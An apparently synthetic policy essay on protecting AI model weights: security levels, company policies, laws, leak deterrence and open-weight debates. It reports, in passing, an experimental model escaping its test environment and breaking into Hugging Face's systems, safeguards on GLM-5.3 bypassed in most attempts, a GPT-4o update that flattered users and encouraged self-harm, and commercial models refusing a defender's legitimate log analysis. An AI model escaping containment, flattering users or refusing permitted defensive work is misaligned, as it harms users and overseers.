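The usual yardstick for this risk comes from a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which attackers could manage each one. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

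| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

According to the RAND report, SL5 was impossible at the time, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres. So a developer can plausibly keep weights from most criminals, but probably not yet from a determined major power.

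These levels apply to weights, not scaffolds. They also rank attackers, and nobody attacked Anthropic in March 2026. A later RAND report defines similar levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It calls these "far harder to contain" than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A secret method inside a scaffold could count as such an insight, but meeting RAND's levels can't keep it secret if the company ships the code that contains it.

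### What companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, began in 2023. Anthropic says it promised to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft of the weights if a model became capable of, for example, helping to make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

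Version 3 of the policy, from early 2026, weakened that link. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a cautious company might otherwise fall behind. It recommends SL4 for the industry in some cases but does not promise to reach it alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the recommendation, which covers threats from insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic's current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

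Anthropic's argument has some merit. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can steal from the one with weaker security, so the other company's extra spending on security doesn't delay the thief. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to be the first to improve its security.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly recommended RAND security levels based on how dangerous a model's abilities were, and OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security for highly capable models. These companies consider scaffolds when they test what a model can do, but their security commitments apply to the model weights.

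### Duties under state and EU law

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law counts theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A company whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty to report the theft under this rule until someone had been injured or killed, when much of the time to prepare would have passed.

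New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own security plan, which readers can't tell from the published framework alone.

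The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the EU presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, whether or not the developer published the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

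Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The American export rule of January 2025 had a similar exemption.

None of these laws imposes a separate duty to secure scaffolds. They would not have required Anthropic to report the Claude Code leak merely because the source became public.

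### Whom the law can slow

Once weights or code have escaped, the effect of the law depends mostly on who has them:

| Recipient | What can slow them | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | lawsuits, contracts, customers who ask about the origin of code | they can pay for a careful rewrite |
| Start-ups | the same, and investors who fear a lawsuit | some are abroad, or have no money to lose |
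| Hobbyists | takedown notices, closure of accounts | there are too many to sue, and they keep their copies |
| Criminals | prosecution, cloud companies that refuse service | they hide their identity and already risk prison |
| Foreign states | controls on chips, sanctions on companies | American courts can't make them delete a file |

The best argument for legal protections is that they can work without reaching every recipient directly. Most people depend on a few websites to find files and a few cloud companies to run large models. If those businesses obey the law, even a hobbyist who has never heard of trade secrets will find a leaked model harder to use. This indirect enforcement works less well for scaffolds, which run on a laptop, and for smaller models.

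An example with invented numbers shows how much this delay is worth. A developer finishes a model that is better than any other at finding flaws in software. An open-weight model will match it five months later. After two months, someone steals the weights and posts them online, so three months remain. Delay beyond that point achieves nothing, because everyone can then get the same ability elsewhere:

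useful delay = the smaller of (legal delay, months until an open model catches up)

Suppose a large firm's lawyers would keep it away from the stolen file for two years, but only three months of that count. Takedowns delay a hobbyist by two weeks of searching, and a criminal group needs one week to find a copy and rent servers under a false name. A foreign intelligence service downloads the file on the first day.

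Security that prevented the theft would have delayed the criminals by the full three months, about twelve times as long as the law did. It would have delayed the intelligence service by three months too, if it had been strong enough to keep that service out.

The length of the open-weight gap mainly changes the useful delay for people who obey the law. If the open model needed two years instead of five months, the large firm's useful delay would rise from three months to 22 months, but the criminals' would still be one week. For a scaffold like Claude Code, the useful delay is close to zero for everyone, because good alternatives were available before the leak.

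### Whether anyone uses the time

A delay makes people safer only if someone uses it. The best evidence that people do comes from a restricted release, not a lawsuit. In April 2026, Anthropic gave trusted security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, instead of releasing it generally. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that also had strong cyberattack abilities.

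These figures come from Anthropic's researchers, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Even a fix can help attackers, because software projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this with the web browser Firefox. It produced working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. In the attack they describe, loading a web page was enough to let someone read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

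Defenders can reply that this is a reason to deliver updates faster, not to give up the head start. Without it, attackers could have used the same tools to find flaws that had no fix. But the head start is worth less than its length suggests, particularly for hospitals and small businesses that install updates slowly.

Time after a leak is also harder to use than time before a planned release, because the developer first has to notice the leak and work out what escaped. Venable advises companies to sort the material immediately into copyrighted work, trade secrets, passwords and other credentials, and personal data, because each needs a different response. A company can replace an exposed password in minutes, but it has no comparable fix for a leaked model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A few months would not be enough to develop and distribute new vaccines.

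### Whether the law slows the right people

Legal protections delay criminals and hostile states the least, which is the strongest objection to relying on that delay. Companies that avoid a leaked model for fear of a lawsuit probably would not have used it to attack a power station.

A supporter could answer that many harmful users are neither skilled nor determined. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Users did not need to steal or build those models. Axios reports in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) concern among security researchers that cheap open models lower the barrier for would-be hackers. Removing a leaked model from the obvious websites might put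 off some of these people. A state that could steal the weights may already have skilled hackers and its own models, so it might gain less from the theft than a small gang would.

Legal deterrence works for crimes that many people commit on a small scale. It is much weaker against a catastrophe that one capable group could cause, because deterring 99 out of 100 would-be users still leaves one who could succeed. Policies against the worst dangers therefore have to rely mainly on preventing the model weights from leaking.

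### Secure, publish or prepare

People who favour strict security can accept nearly all of these doubts about the law. Their best argument is that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps its weights secret can still publish them later. Casper and colleagues give the example of an update to GPT-4o, a model hosted by OpenAI. When outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting a model also lets the developer watch for misuse and close accounts. Good security protects all of these safeguards, because a stolen copy has none of them.

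Advocates of open weights argue that control by a few companies is itself dangerous, a case that doesn't require defending theft. They gained a good example in 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenMined, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, but the models refused because the logs were full of malicious commands and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team used GLM-5.2 instead, on terms that no provider could change.

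Open weights also let independent researchers study models closely and people adapt them for needs that large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal. These are strong reasons to publish most models, but they don't show that every model is safe to publish. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

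Some open-weight developers have tried a compromise. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. That gave defenders some warning, but far less than the months Anthropic's partners had. The released model's safeguards were also weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

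A third group would focus mainly on preparing society for the spread of dangerous models. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Its author wants governments to plan for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put less effort into export bans and more into securing government and business systems. A August 2025 finding by Epoch AI gives this view some support: models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

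Unlike security or law, preparation works no matter how the attacker got the model. A hospital with up-to-date software and good backups is safer whether the attacker uses stolen weights, a published model or no AI at all. Preparation is also slow and expensive, and most of the people who have to do it don't build the models. They would benefit from every extra month that better security at an AI company could give them.
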